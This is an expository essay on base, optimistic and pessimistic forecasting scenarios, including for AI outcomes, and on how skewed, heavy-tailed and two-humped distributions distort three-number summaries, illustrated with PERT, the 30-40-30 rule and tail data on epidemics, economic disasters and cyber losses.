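# Optimistic, base and pessimistic AI scenarios when outcomes are skewed or heavy-tailed

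## The base, optimistic and pessimistic convention

A three-scenario forecast describes an uncertain future through a base case, an optimistic case and a pessimistic case. Project managers, companies and stock analysts have used the format for decades, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it for questions such as when very capable systems will arrive and how hard they will be to make safe. The base case is the forecaster's central scenario. It may be the most likely outcome, the median or some kind of average, and forecasters do not always state which. The other two cases usually sit on either side of it, and a reader can easily assume they are symmetric.

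### Where the three cases come from

The best-known arithmetic for three cases comes from military planning. In January 1958 the U.S. Navy's Special Projects Office started a study of how to plan and monitor the Fleet Ballistic Missile programme, which produced the Polaris missile. The programme involved perhaps 5,000 separate events, much of the work was research that nobody had done before, and the existing schedules carried no measure of doubt. Engineers told the study team that the only realistic way to estimate such work was to give a range. The team called its method PERT, and the U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task* (1958) sets out the procedure. For each activity, an interviewer asks the engineer responsible for three times:

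- an optimistic time, *a*, which the activity has practically no hope of beating;
- a likely time, *M*, the single most probable one;
- a pessimistic time, *b*, which the activity might need about once in a hundred tries.

The team then estimated the expected time, meaning the average over many repetitions, as

(a + 4M + b) / 6

A task with optimistic, most likely and pessimistic times of 4, 6 and 20 weeks therefore has an expected time of (4 + 24 + 20) / 6 = 8 weeks. The formula always puts the expected time one third of the way from the most likely time to the midpoint of the two extremes, which is 12 weeks here.

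The weights have little empirical support. In *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) modelled each activity with a beta distribution, a family of curves with fixed ends, and took one sixth of the distance between the ends as its standard deviation (a measure of spread). Finding the exact average then required solving a cubic equation, so they used the simple formula as a close enough approximation. They admitted that they had no data and had chosen the curve by intuition, and they planned to make the weights adjustable. Analysts kept asking where the curve had come from, and Clark (1962), one of the four co-authors, eventually answered them in a letter to the journal that had published the paper.

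PERT let the likely time fall anywhere between the optimistic and pessimistic times. The PERT team noticed that engineers often put it nearer the optimistic time, so they did not use it as the average. The pessimistic time excluded "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes, so it was not a worst case. It also excluded the failure of a research project if all the experts had expected the project to succeed.

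Scenario planning in business grew out of dissatisfaction with planning systems like the one the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used in the 1960s, which looked six years ahead and projected more of the same. Wack (1985), who ran Shell's business environment division in the 1970s, recounts in *Scenarios* how planners in the French subsidiary took up the scenario method of the American strategist Herman Kahn. They combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, to get four scenarios. The worldwide set that followed also had four, including a "surprise-free" scenario taken almost unchanged from the old planning system. Wack thought that such a scenario rarely comes true but belongs in the set because managers who recognise their own outlook in it are less likely to reject the whole exercise.

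Wack criticized scenarios that only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. He thought Shell's first worldwide scenarios had this fault, and the company's top managers could not base any decision on them. High, middle and low values of a single variable have the same fault, so Shell's use of scenarios gives little support to the three-case format.

In investment research the optimistic, base and pessimistic cases are called bull, base and bear. According to the teaching case *The Risk-Reward Framework at Morgan Stanley Research*, the bank began introducing a worldwide framework in 2007 in which analysts value a company under all three cases, instead of giving the traditional single estimate. Here too, the bull and bear cases need not be equally far from the base case. The bank's stock pickers paid particular attention to the skew between the bull and bear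 valuations when they chose their recommendations for *Vintage Values 2024* (2024).

Some evidence suggests that these cases are informative. *Can Analysts Assess Fundamental Risk and Valuation Uncertainty?* (Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2016) found that a wider spread between an analyst's cases predicted larger valuation errors later, and that lopsided cases conveyed something about lopsided risk. The analyst's central forecast deserves more suspicion. *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Piotroski and Joos) found that when analysts expected a share price to rise, the shares tended to disappoint more the closer the forecast was to the analyst's own upside scenario.

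### Why people like the format

The convention is attractive because three stories are easier to remember and repeat to a colleague than a probability curve. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, a consultant's guide based on 25 years of building them, presents scenarios as a middle course between the false certainty of a single forecast and the paralysis that can set in when anything seems possible. It recommends always identifying a base case, because decision-makers deserve a specific view of the future. It also recommends short, catchy names, since an organisation will not use scenarios that nobody remembers. Scenarios also make bad outcomes easier to discuss, because a junior employee can talk about one that is already on the official list without contradicting the boss.

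The format also avoids false precision. Someone who could not defend a 7% probability for an event may still be able to describe what would happen if it occurred. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) make this case for AI in warfare in *The Rise of the Futurists*. They consider the probabilities nearly impossible to calculate and note that planners who use probabilities tend to round small ones down to zero. Their example of a useful scenario is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal officials, and neither finding depended on how likely such an attack was. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, recommends scenario planning because, in its view, neither AI experts nor trained forecasters have predicted AI reliably.

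Advocates of scenarios also criticize sets of three. McKinsey advises at least four because, it says, "Show three and people always pick the middle one." That is a consultant's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but Montgomery and Nelson also warn that decision-makers tend to anchor on one scenario, letting it pull all their later estimates towards it, even when they have several. McKinsey also objects to scenarios that run along a single scale from very good to very bad, and to outer cases that are too mild. In 2001, one investment bank took a 5% fall in revenue as its worst case, and the downturn that followed was much deeper.

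### Median, mean, mode and tails

Suppose a commuter's train is late by these numbers of minutes on eleven mornings: 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 15 and 60. The *mode*, the most common value, is 2. The *median*, with as many mornings below it as above it, is 4. The *mean* is the total of 110 divided by eleven, which is 10, although nine of the eleven trains were less late than that. The 60-minute delay accounts for most of the gap between the mean and the median. If that delay had been 170 minutes, the mean would have doubled to 20, while the median and the mode would not have changed. In a forecast, the mean is also called the *expected value*, and each possible outcome counts towards it in proportion to its probability.

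A *percentile* is the value below which a given share of outcomes lies. The commuter's 90th percentile is roughly 15 minutes, so about 90% of her delays are shorter than that. Her delays are also *skewed*, meaning they extend further on one side of the median than the other. They reach 2 minutes below it and 56 minutes above it.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that, of the trains that run more than 10 minutes late, half run more than 20 minutes late. If the chance halves again with every further 10 minutes, it falls exponentially, and about one in 33,000 of these trains will be more than 160 minutes late. If the chance instead halves each time the delay doubles, one in 16 will be that late, and the distribution is heavy-tailed. This second version has a *power-law tail*, or fat tail, in which the chance of exceeding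 *x* falls as *x* to the power of minus alpha. Alpha is 1 here. With an alpha of 2, each doubling of the delay would cut the chance to a quarter, so a smaller alpha means a fatter tail. The two versions give the same chance of a delay over 20 minutes but differ by a factor of about 2,000 at 160 minutes, a difference that a commuter with eleven mornings of records could not detect.

Skew and heavy tails can occur separately. A share price that makes equally extreme moves up and down has heavy tails but no skew. The PERT curve can be strongly skewed, but it ends at the pessimistic time, so it has no heavy tail.

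### Three senses of symmetry

People who call a set of scenarios balanced may mean that the optimistic and pessimistic cases lie equally far from the base, that they are equally probable, or that they get equal space and emphasis. A set can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a forecaster's base case is that an economy will grow by 3% next year. She publishes a pessimistic case of 0% and an optimistic case of 6%, with one page of text for each. The two cases are equally far from the base and get equal space, but she privately believes that growth has a 5% chance of being 0% or lower and a 20% chance of being 6% or higher. She therefore thinks growth is four times as likely to reach the optimistic case as to fall to the pessimistic one, and her readers cannot tell. She could instead publish the 10th and 90th percentiles of her beliefs, which might be 1% and 8%. Growth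 would then have the same 10% chance of falling to the pessimistic case as of reaching the optimistic one, but the optimistic case would be 5 points from the base and the pessimistic case only 2. When beliefs are skewed like hers, a forecaster generally has to choose between outer cases that are equally far from the base and outer cases that are equally likely.

Whether the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios are equally far from the base can depend on whether distance is measured as a difference or a ratio. The United Nations publishes low and high population scenarios that subtract or add half a child per woman, so the assumptions are symmetric. Nater (2024) reports in *UN population scenarios* that they lead to just under 7 billion and 14.4 billion people by 2100. The central projection is 10.2 billion, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD, so the high case is about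 4 billion above the centre and the low case a little over 3 billion below it. Most of this asymmetry disappears in ratios, since the high figure is about 1.4 times the central one and the central figure is about 1.5 times the low one. Ratios suit population better because extra births lead to further births a generation later.

Sources describe even the central projection differently. Nater calls it both the most likely projection and the median, while the UN Population Division's *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024) ties it to the means of several thousand simulated paths and also urges users to look at the ranges around it.

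### Outcomes of what?

"AI outcomes" can refer to different quantities, as in two sets of three scenarios that Convergence Analysis describes. The AI company Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios differ in how difficult it is to make AI safe. The economist Anton Korinek's scenarios differ in timing: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) in about 20 years, or the same in about five.

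The shape of the distribution changes with the quantity. Deaths caused by AI can't fall below zero or exceed the number of people alive, so if the base case is no deaths, no optimistic case can be better. Economic growth can be positive or negative, but it compounds over several decades, which stretches the high side of the distribution. Arrival dates can't be in the past but can be arbitrarily far in the future. A person who sees a 10% chance that general intelligence never arrives can name a median date but has no mean date. Welfare, in the sense of how well lives go overall, covers all the other quantities. It has no agreed unit, and the shape of its distribution depends on moral judgements such as how much the loss of future generations would matter.

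It is also not always obvious which end of a scale is "optimistic". Convergence Analysis points out that a later arrival of AI may look better on dates alone, but an earlier one might be better if AI proves easy to make safe.

The three-scenario convention may mislead people when outcomes are skewed or heavy-tailed. If the optimistic and pessimistic cases are of equal size, readers might not see that one side stretches much further than the other, holds more of the probability, or matters more to the people who would live through it. But readers may also understand that three cases are only a sketch, and a more exact picture might lose more in clarity than it gained in accuracy. Judging whether the sketch misleads requires some idea of the distribution's real shape, which nobody can observe directly for AI.

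## What skew and heavy tails do to a three-number summary

For a distribution with a known formula, however, anyone can calculate what a low, middle and high number preserve and lose.

### Lognormal outcomes

A quantity has a *lognormal* distribution if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Lognormals arise when many independent factors multiply, or when something grows for a long time at an uncertain rate. Suppose a forecaster expects an economy to grow at a constant rate for 50 years, and her distribution for that rate is normal with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Her distribution for the economy's final size is then lognormal. The standard deviation of that size's logarithm, called *sigma*, is 50 × 0.02 = 1.

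If we measure the economy as a multiple of its median size, the median is 1. The natural logarithm of its size follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1, and 90% of a bell curve's area lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. The 90th percentile of the economy's size is therefore e^1.28, or 3.60 (e is about 2.718), and the 10th percentile is e^−1.28, or 0.28. These are equally far from the median as ratios, but the 90th percentile is 2.60 above it and the 10th only 0.72 below. The mean of a lognormal with median 1 is e^(sigma²/2), which is 1.65 here, and about 69% of outcomes fall below it.

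Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.28 as her pessimistic case and, for balance, puts her optimistic case the same distance above the median, at 1.72. The economy then has a 10% chance of ending up below the pessimistic case and a 29% chance of ending up above the optimistic one.

If she is less sure about growth, and the standard deviation of the rate is 4 points, sigma is 2. The median is still 1 because her central growth rate is the same, but the 90th percentile rises to 12.98 and the mean to 7.39. About 84% of outcomes fall below the mean. Doubling the standard deviation of the growth rate has multiplied the mean by about 4.5 but left the base case unchanged, if the base case is the median.

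The gap between the mean and the median comes from the upper tail. The top tenth of outcomes supplies about 39% of the mean when sigma is 1 and about 76% when sigma is 2. Weighting each outcome by its size shifts the bell curve of logarithms to the right by sigma standard deviations. The top tenth's share therefore equals the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.28 minus sigma.

Outcomes above the 90th percentile also average far more than the 90th percentile itself. Their average is 6.4 when sigma is 1. When sigma is 2, it is 56, more than four times the 12.98 that a reader would see as the optimistic case.

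### The 30-40-30 rule

A forecaster who needs a mean from three percentiles has to weight them. One popular rule gives the 10th percentile a weight of 30%, the median 40% and the 90th percentile 30%. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) traces the rule to a 1972 memo by Roy Swanson at the oil company Exxon. Swanson proposed it to estimate average oil reserves, having found by trial that it worked for modestly skewed distributions. The oil and gas industry then adopted it widely, although many analysts believe that the size of reserves is lognormally distributed and sometimes very skewed.

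When sigma is 1, the rule gives

0.3 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3.60 = 1.56,

which is 5% below the true mean of 1.65. When sigma is 2, it gives

0.3 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 12.98 = 4.32,

which is 42% below the true mean of 7.39. Different weights would not rescue it, as long as the two outer cases get equal weight. Even if the forecaster ignored the median and gave each outer case 50%, she would get only 6.53.

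According to Bickel and colleagues, an early textbook author, Robert Megill, had already found errors of about 10% for typical drilling prospects and 45% for field sizes across a whole region. Megill still saw some value in the bias, because a low estimate protects a company against uncertainty. Bickel and colleagues reject this because they think decision-makers should get unbiased estimates of the risks they face. They call applying the rule directly to lognormal variables "an unacceptable professional practice."

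The rule's best-known defence is that the far tail isn't real. The consultant Pete Rose argued that oil fields larger than the 99th percentile of a fitted lognormal turn up much less than 1% of the time, so analysts should cut the distribution off there. In Rose's example, the rule's error then falls to 1.5%. Bickel and colleagues found an error of 10% for another lognormal cut off at the top, and in both cases the rule missed more than half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The effect of the cut depends on sigma. Removing the top 1% of outcomes from the lognormal with a sigma of 2 lowers its mean from 7.39 to 4.69, so a forecaster who does this needs a good reason to think that those outcomes can't happen.

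Other fixed weights can also put the mean too high or too low. If task times were lognormal with a median of 1, and the optimistic and pessimistic times were the 1st and 99th percentiles, the PERT formula would estimate a mean of 1.97 for a sigma of 1, which is 19% too high. For a sigma of 2 it would estimate 17.5, more than twice the true mean. The statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey proposed weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5% on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Their estimate is within 2% of the mean for a sigma of 1 but 24% too low for a sigma of 2.

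A better repair is to work in logarithms, as Bickel and colleagues recommend. The forecaster uses the 30-40-30 weights to calculate the mean and variance of the logarithms of her three percentiles, then puts those into the formula for a lognormal mean. The estimated mean is 1.64 when sigma is 1 and 7.18 when sigma is 2, errors of 0.7% and 2.9%. The estimates are this close because the forecaster also uses the fact that the distribution is lognormal, which the three percentiles alone do not establish.

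### Power laws

A three-number summary can miss more of a power law than of a lognormal. For a power law with an alpha of 1.2 and a smallest possible outcome of 1, the median is 1.78 and the mean is 6. The top 1% of outcomes holds about 46% of the total. About 88% of outcomes are smaller than the mean, and the 90th percentile is 6.81, only slightly above the mean.

| | Lognormal, sigma 1 | Lognormal, sigma 2 | Power law, alpha 1.2 |
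|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1.78 |
| 90th percentile | 3.60 | 12.98 | 6.81 |
| Mean | 1.65 | 7.39 | 6 |
| 30-40-30 estimate of the mean | 1.56 | 4.32 | 3.08 |
| Share of the mean from the top tenth | 39% | 76% | 68% |
| Average outcome above the 90th percentile | 6.4 | 56 | 41 |

The power law looks milder than the lognormal with a sigma of 2 if you compare only their three percentiles. A lognormal with a sigma of about 1.05 can have the same median and 90th percentile as the power law, but its mean is 3.1, roughly half the power law's. So a reader who knows only the base and optimistic cases can't tell whether the mean is 3 or 6. The three percentiles also change much less with alpha than the mean does. If alpha were 1.1, the median would rise from 1.78 to 1.88 and the 90th percentile from 6.81 to 8.11, while the mean would nearly double,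 from 6 to 11.

The mean is the sum of contributions from bands of outcomes that double in size, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. With an alpha of 1.2, each band is about 44% as likely as the one before, but its outcomes are twice as large, so it contributes about 87% as much to the mean. The contributions are 0.78, 0.68, 0.59 and so on, and they add up to 6. With an alpha of 1, each band is half as likely and its outcomes are twice as large, so every band contributes the same amount, and the total over infinitely many bands is infinite. With an alpha of 0.8, each band contributes about 15% more than the one before. The mean is therefore infinite when alpha is 1 or less, although the median and every other percentile are still finite.

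The St Petersburg lottery, a puzzle about gambling, works in the same way. It pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024).

Infinite means can also come from ordinary-looking calculations. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then one divided by that number has an infinite mean. Chen and Wang use this example to show that infinite-mean models are not exotic. In project planning, a job's duration is the amount of work divided by the team's speed. If the speed were equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum, the expected duration would be infinite.

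### Why averages settle slowly

Under the law of large numbers, averages of independent observations normally get closer to the true mean as the observations accumulate. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) proves that these averages settle on a finite value if and only if the mean is finite. The mean is finite when alpha is 1.2, so the averages do settle, but the theorem does not guarantee that they settle quickly.

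The mean is hard to estimate because so much of it comes from very rare outcomes. With an alpha of 1.2, nearly a third of it comes from outcomes that occur less than once in a thousand draws, and a tenth comes from outcomes that occur less than once in a million. A little over a third of samples of 1,000 contain none of the once-in-a-thousand outcomes, and those samples average around 4.1, compared with a true mean of 6. Other samples contain one enormous outcome that makes their averages far too high, and in neither case can an analyst tell from the sample that the average is wrong.

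For a bell curve, four times as much data halves the typical error of an average. With an alpha of 1.2, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. Taleb's earlier paper *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates that a power law with an alpha of 3 needs 543 observations to match what averaging 30 observations achieves for a bell curve. With an alpha of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular saying that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, a power law needs more than a billion times as many observations as a bell curve.

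### The argument against point forecasts

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) use these facts to make a general objection to such forecasts. They were writing about the COVID-19 pandemic, and they thought that both the forecasters and the people who criticized the forecasts for missing had misunderstood the problem.

A forecast of the average is only meaningful if the law of large numbers makes sample averages settle within a reasonable time. If alpha is 1 or less, there is no mean for them to settle on, so Taleb and colleagues consider the variable impossible to forecast. If alpha is between 1 and 2, the necessary data are often unavailable. They treat any variable with an alpha of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice, which they call a conservative rule of thumb.

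They also argue that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. In one lognormal they plot, very close to the one above with a sigma of 2, 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean. A forecaster who correctly stated the mean would usually seem to have been too high, and one whose number happened to match the outcome would not have shown any skill.

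Their other main step concerns growth. Small errors in a growth rate become large errors in the quantity that grows, because the rate is in an exponent. If the total growth over a period follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, the resulting quantity follows a power law. They drew a million growth figures from an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 and raised e to each one. The result has an alpha of 0.5 and therefore an infinite mean. This step matters most for AI, since many AI forecasts concern things that compound, such as output, investment or the speed of research. A forecaster who is only modestly uncertain about the growth rate can still have no useful average for the level.

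They recommend studying the tail itself instead, and point out that the Netherlands designs its dykes for extreme sea levels, not the average one. Navaie similarly argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but that when losses have a long tail, the remaining 0.1% may include a catastrophe.

Critics of pandemic forecasting disagreed about what was wrong with it. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other things. A summary from the International Institute of Forecasters, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), reports that Ioannidis thought forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on single values at all. The statistician Andrew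 Gelman sided with Taleb on this point in a blog post, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard." A reader of the post complained that none of the influential pandemic forecasts had been single numbers, and that Taleb's paper gave no example of one.

The argument applies only partly to three-scenario forecasts, and most strongly to a base case presented as a mean. The median and the 10th and 90th percentiles exist however fat the tail is, and ordinary amounts of data are enough to estimate them. Taleb and colleagues similarly concede that the chance of exceeding a given threshold can be forecast even when the average can't. But they think such chances are nearly useless for managing risk, because they don't show how far past the threshold the outcome will go. For the power law with an alpha of 1.2, outcomes that pass any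 given threshold average six times that threshold.

Presenting three cases also lets readers mistake an extreme case for a prediction. Gelman describes how the columnist John Fund attacked the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson for overestimating deaths from past health crises. Fund had compared the actual deaths with the upper bounds of Ferguson's forecasts, which are generally too high by design.

### Outcomes with a limit

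The most direct reply to Taleb and colleagues is that real quantities have limits, so only mathematical models can have infinite means. A war can't kill more people than there are, and a lender can't lose more than it has lent. If a quantity always lies between 0 and some limit, its mean can't exceed that limit, and *Bounded Statistics* (2018) proves in one line that its variance and all similar measures are finite too.

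Taleb accepts the mathematics. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) list natural limits for wars, earthquakes, floods and company sales, among other things. They propose a way to calculate a finite mean for a variable when its data make the mean look infinite. They stretch the scale so that the limit lies infinitely far away, fit a power law on that scale, and then convert the result back.

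A finite mean can still be very hard to estimate when it depends heavily on the distribution's upper limit. For example, a power law with an alpha of 0.8 and a minimum of 1 has a mean of about 12 if it is cut off at 1,000 and about 59 if it is cut off at a million. The median is about 2.4 in both cases. The limit matters much less when alpha is 1.2, where the mean is 4.5 with a cutoff of 1,000, 5.6 with a cutoff of a million, and 6 with no limit.

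Even if everyone agrees on the limit, the shape of the tail below it affects the average. The physicist Álvaro Corral tested this in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) for pandemics that kill more than 200,000 people, using world population as the limit and an alpha of 0.617 throughout. The average death toll is 17.9 million if the power law stops at the limit, 25.7 million under the stretching method that Cirillo and Taleb had applied to pandemics, and 2.6 million if the tail fades out gradually from about a hundredth of the world's population. No historical pandemic has come close enough to the limit to show which version is right. Corral concludes that calculating such averages is pointless and recommends other measures of risk.

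Insurers are in a better position, because policy limits and building values cap many of their losses well within the range they observe. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes how the points for the few largest claims then bend away from the straight line that a power law would make on a suitable plot, and gives a statistical test for such a cap. The test can detect a cap only if some claims have come near it.

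Sums of observations from a power law with a cut-off do eventually follow a bell curve, but according to *Cooling gases with Levy flights*, this typically takes about a thousand terms or more. For this reason, Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models can remain useful in a finite world. These models often fit the data better over the range that anyone has seen, and a limit chosen for convenience can give varying or misleading results.

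An upper limit on an outcome helps a forecaster choose a pessimistic case when the limit is near. An unemployment rate of 5% can rise at most twentyfold, and a pessimistic case of 20% covers much of the possible range. Deaths in a catastrophe can run from none to billions, so a limit gives the forecaster little help. Only data can show whether real outcomes have tails this heavy.

### Two humps

Some distributions mislead because they have a gap in the middle, even when their tails are thin. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will either leave economic growth roughly where it is or make it explosive. She gives a 60% chance to annual growth of about 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a 40% chance to growth of about 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

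Her mean is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.8%, but she sees about a 0.5% chance that growth will fall within 5 points of it. If her pessimistic case is 3% and her optimistic case is 30%, a "moderate" base case in between describes a world she does not expect. A government relying on wage and tax projections for 14% growth would be unprepared for either outcome she thinks likely.

The median does better here, but a small change in her probabilities can move it a lot. It is about 4%, at the upper edge of the near-normal hump, and her 10th and 90th percentiles are about 2% and 33%. Someone who reads 2%, 4% and 33% as pessimistic, base and optimistic cases could easily think explosive growth is a remote possibility, although she gives it a 40% chance. If she instead gave it 45% and then raised that to 55%, her median would jump from about 4% to about 23%, while her mean would rise only from about 15%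 to 18%.

Unless growth jumps, it has to pass through 14% as it rises from 3% to 30%, so a middle figure may describe a short transition even if it describes no lasting state. A two-humped distribution may also reflect disagreement within a group instead of one person's beliefs. If half of a panel is sure of normal growth and half is sure of explosive growth, the average of their forecasts has a gap in the middle, and no panel member holds the average view. In both cases the natural summary is two scenarios with a probability for each. A third scenario between them adds something only if the forecaster can say why the world would stay there.

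### When three numbers do no harm

Three numbers can summarize a distribution well when it has one hump, modest skew and limits that are not far away. In *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, Keefer and Bodily (1983) tested a range of formulas on 78 beta distributions, the family that PERT uses. The average error in estimating the mean was about 0.02% for the Pearson-Tukey weights and 0.05% for the 30-40-30 rule. The original PERT formula did badly, with an average error in absolute terms more than a thousand times that of the Pearson-Tukey weights. The tests assumed that experts state each percentile exactly, so they measure only the error that the summary adds.

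The consultant John D. Cook reached a compatible result for distributions outside that family in *Swanson's rule of thumb*. He found that the 30-40-30 rule works well for gamma distributions, which usually have little skew, and for power laws with an alpha well above 3. The rule gets steadily worse for lognormals as their skew increases.

Three well-chosen points can estimate a mean accurately enough to replace a computer simulation. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many random draws a simulation would need to have a 95% chance of estimating the mean more accurately than a three-point rule. For a lognormal with a sigma of 1, it would need about 2,500 draws to beat the 30-40-30 rule and about 29,500 to beat the Pearson-Tukey weights.

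The error also depends on how people use the numbers. Bickel and colleagues valued an imaginary oil field of uncertain size, lognormal with a sigma of 1. The 30-40-30 rule undervalued the field by 5% when each barrel was worth the same. With the same percentiles, the error grew to 9% when large fields were worth disproportionately more, as they might be if a company had to build expensive infrastructure first, and shrank to 3% when they were worth disproportionately less. In the first case, the rule also understated the variance of the field's value by 60%, which could lead a company bidding against others to pay too much.

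The three numbers also need clear labels. A reader who knows that a distribution is lognormal, with a median of 1 and a 90th percentile of 3.60, can work out every other percentile, the mean and the top tenth's share of the total. She can't do this if the numbers are labelled only "base" and "optimistic". When a decision depends on the middle of the distribution, the tail may not matter much even if it is fat. A commuter who wants to know whether she will usually catch her connection needs the median delay and perhaps the 90th percentile. Whether a rare delay lasts one hour or three would not change her choice of train.

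## What past data show about tails

There is no long record of how advanced AI affects populations or economies, so nobody can measure the tail of its effects directly. Statisticians have measured the tails of some events that AI could plausibly cause or make worse, such as epidemics, economic collapses and failures of widely shared software. The gains from past technologies give some idea of the tail of good outcomes.

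### Deaths in epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, nearly two fifths of the total. If a forecaster used the 90th percentile of this list, 6.5 million deaths, as a pessimistic case, the Black Death's toll would be 21 times as large.

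Cirillo and Taleb estimated alpha by applying their scale-stretching method, with the world's population as the limit, to the roughly 25 of the 72 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Their estimate was about 0.62, which would mean an infinite mean if there were no limit on deaths. They report the inverse of alpha as 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so alpha could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7 within two standard errors. They concede that more data might show a finite mean, but argue that the variance would still be infinite and sample averages still unreliable.

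Ancient death tolls are often guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of their data with each toll randomly changed by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics removed. Alpha was consistently below 1.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed the power law and found that a lognormal could explain the same 72 death tolls equally well. When he drew 72 artificial tolls from that lognormal and ran the same checks, the results looked almost identical to those from the real data. The estimate of alpha also rises as the starting point of the tail rises, as it would with a lognormal. A power law did about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

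Three percentiles would be a poor guide to the average under either model, so this dispute matters less for scenarios than it might seem. Corral's lognormal has a finite mean, but its sigma is 3.58 and its mean is about 350 times its median.

### Economic disasters

The tail of national economic disasters looks much thinner. *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011) defines a disaster as a peak-to-trough fall of about 10% or more in consumption or output per head. Using records going back as far as 1870, it finds 99 consumption disasters in 24 countries and 157 output disasters in 36. A consumption disaster has a chance of about 3.8% a year and reduces consumption by 21.5% on average.

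Consumption can't fall by more than 100%, so Barro and Jin measured each disaster by the ratio of normal consumption to disaster consumption, which has no upper limit. The ratio is 2 for a 50% fall and 10 for a 90% fall. A single power law fitted to all 99 disasters had an alpha of 6.27 but predicted too few of the largest falls. When they allowed alpha to change partway along the distribution, their estimate for falls above 27.5% was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.66 to 6.14.

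Consumption fell by at least 27.5% in only 22 of the 99 disasters, and these determine the estimate of the exponent, alpha. If a country's consumption falls by at least that much, an alpha of 4.16 implies a chance of about one in 18 that the fall will reach 64%. The ends of alpha's confidence interval imply chances of one in 6 and one in 70. An earlier draft of *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* put alpha near 5 instead of 4.16.

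The Overcoming Bias post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* took the earlier estimate to suggest that downturns have no long tail and therefore don't threaten humanity's existence. Barro and Jin were more cautious and imagined a "super disaster" drawn from a much fatter tail, with a 0.01% chance a year. Their 4,653 country-years of output data would have a roughly 63% chance of containing no such event.

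### Cyber losses

Cyber insurers can usually absorb an attack on one company, but they worry more about a single event that hits thousands of their customers. To estimate how often this might happen, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated and shared losses. They found over 150 events with at least two victims. Because the claims did not reveal the full economic losses, the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims they had from each year.

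They found an alpha of 0.74. (They quote 1.74, the exponent for the chance of an event of exactly a given size, which is always one higher.) Events at least ten times as large are therefore about 5.5 times as rare. Their overall range for this factor is 5 to 7, or an alpha of roughly 0.70 to 0.85. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they kept the power law because they were interested in worst cases.

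They extend that power law to estimate that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would happen about once in 206 years. They put the loss at up to $200 billion, which they think insurers could bear, since natural disasters have cost more than that twice in the last 20 years. But when they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of their data, the estimated waiting time had a standard deviation of 621 years. They also assume that dollar losses rise in step with the number of victims. That is only roughly true, since one of the four billion-dollar events in the data ranked seventh by victims.

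Studies of monetary losses have found similar exponents. Chen and Wang list alphas of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Heavy tails are therefore common among the kinds of loss that insurers fear most, though both lists come from papers about infinite-mean models and may favour the heaviest-tailed examples.

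### Gains from innovation

In data on gains, most inventions, patents and start-ups earn little, and a few earn most of the money. Returns are therefore skewed, but this pattern does not identify the shape of the tail. An investor who knew only that a tenth of her start-ups would bring in about 70% of her returns could not tell whether those returns followed a lognormal or a power-law distribution, even though the two imply very different largest wins.

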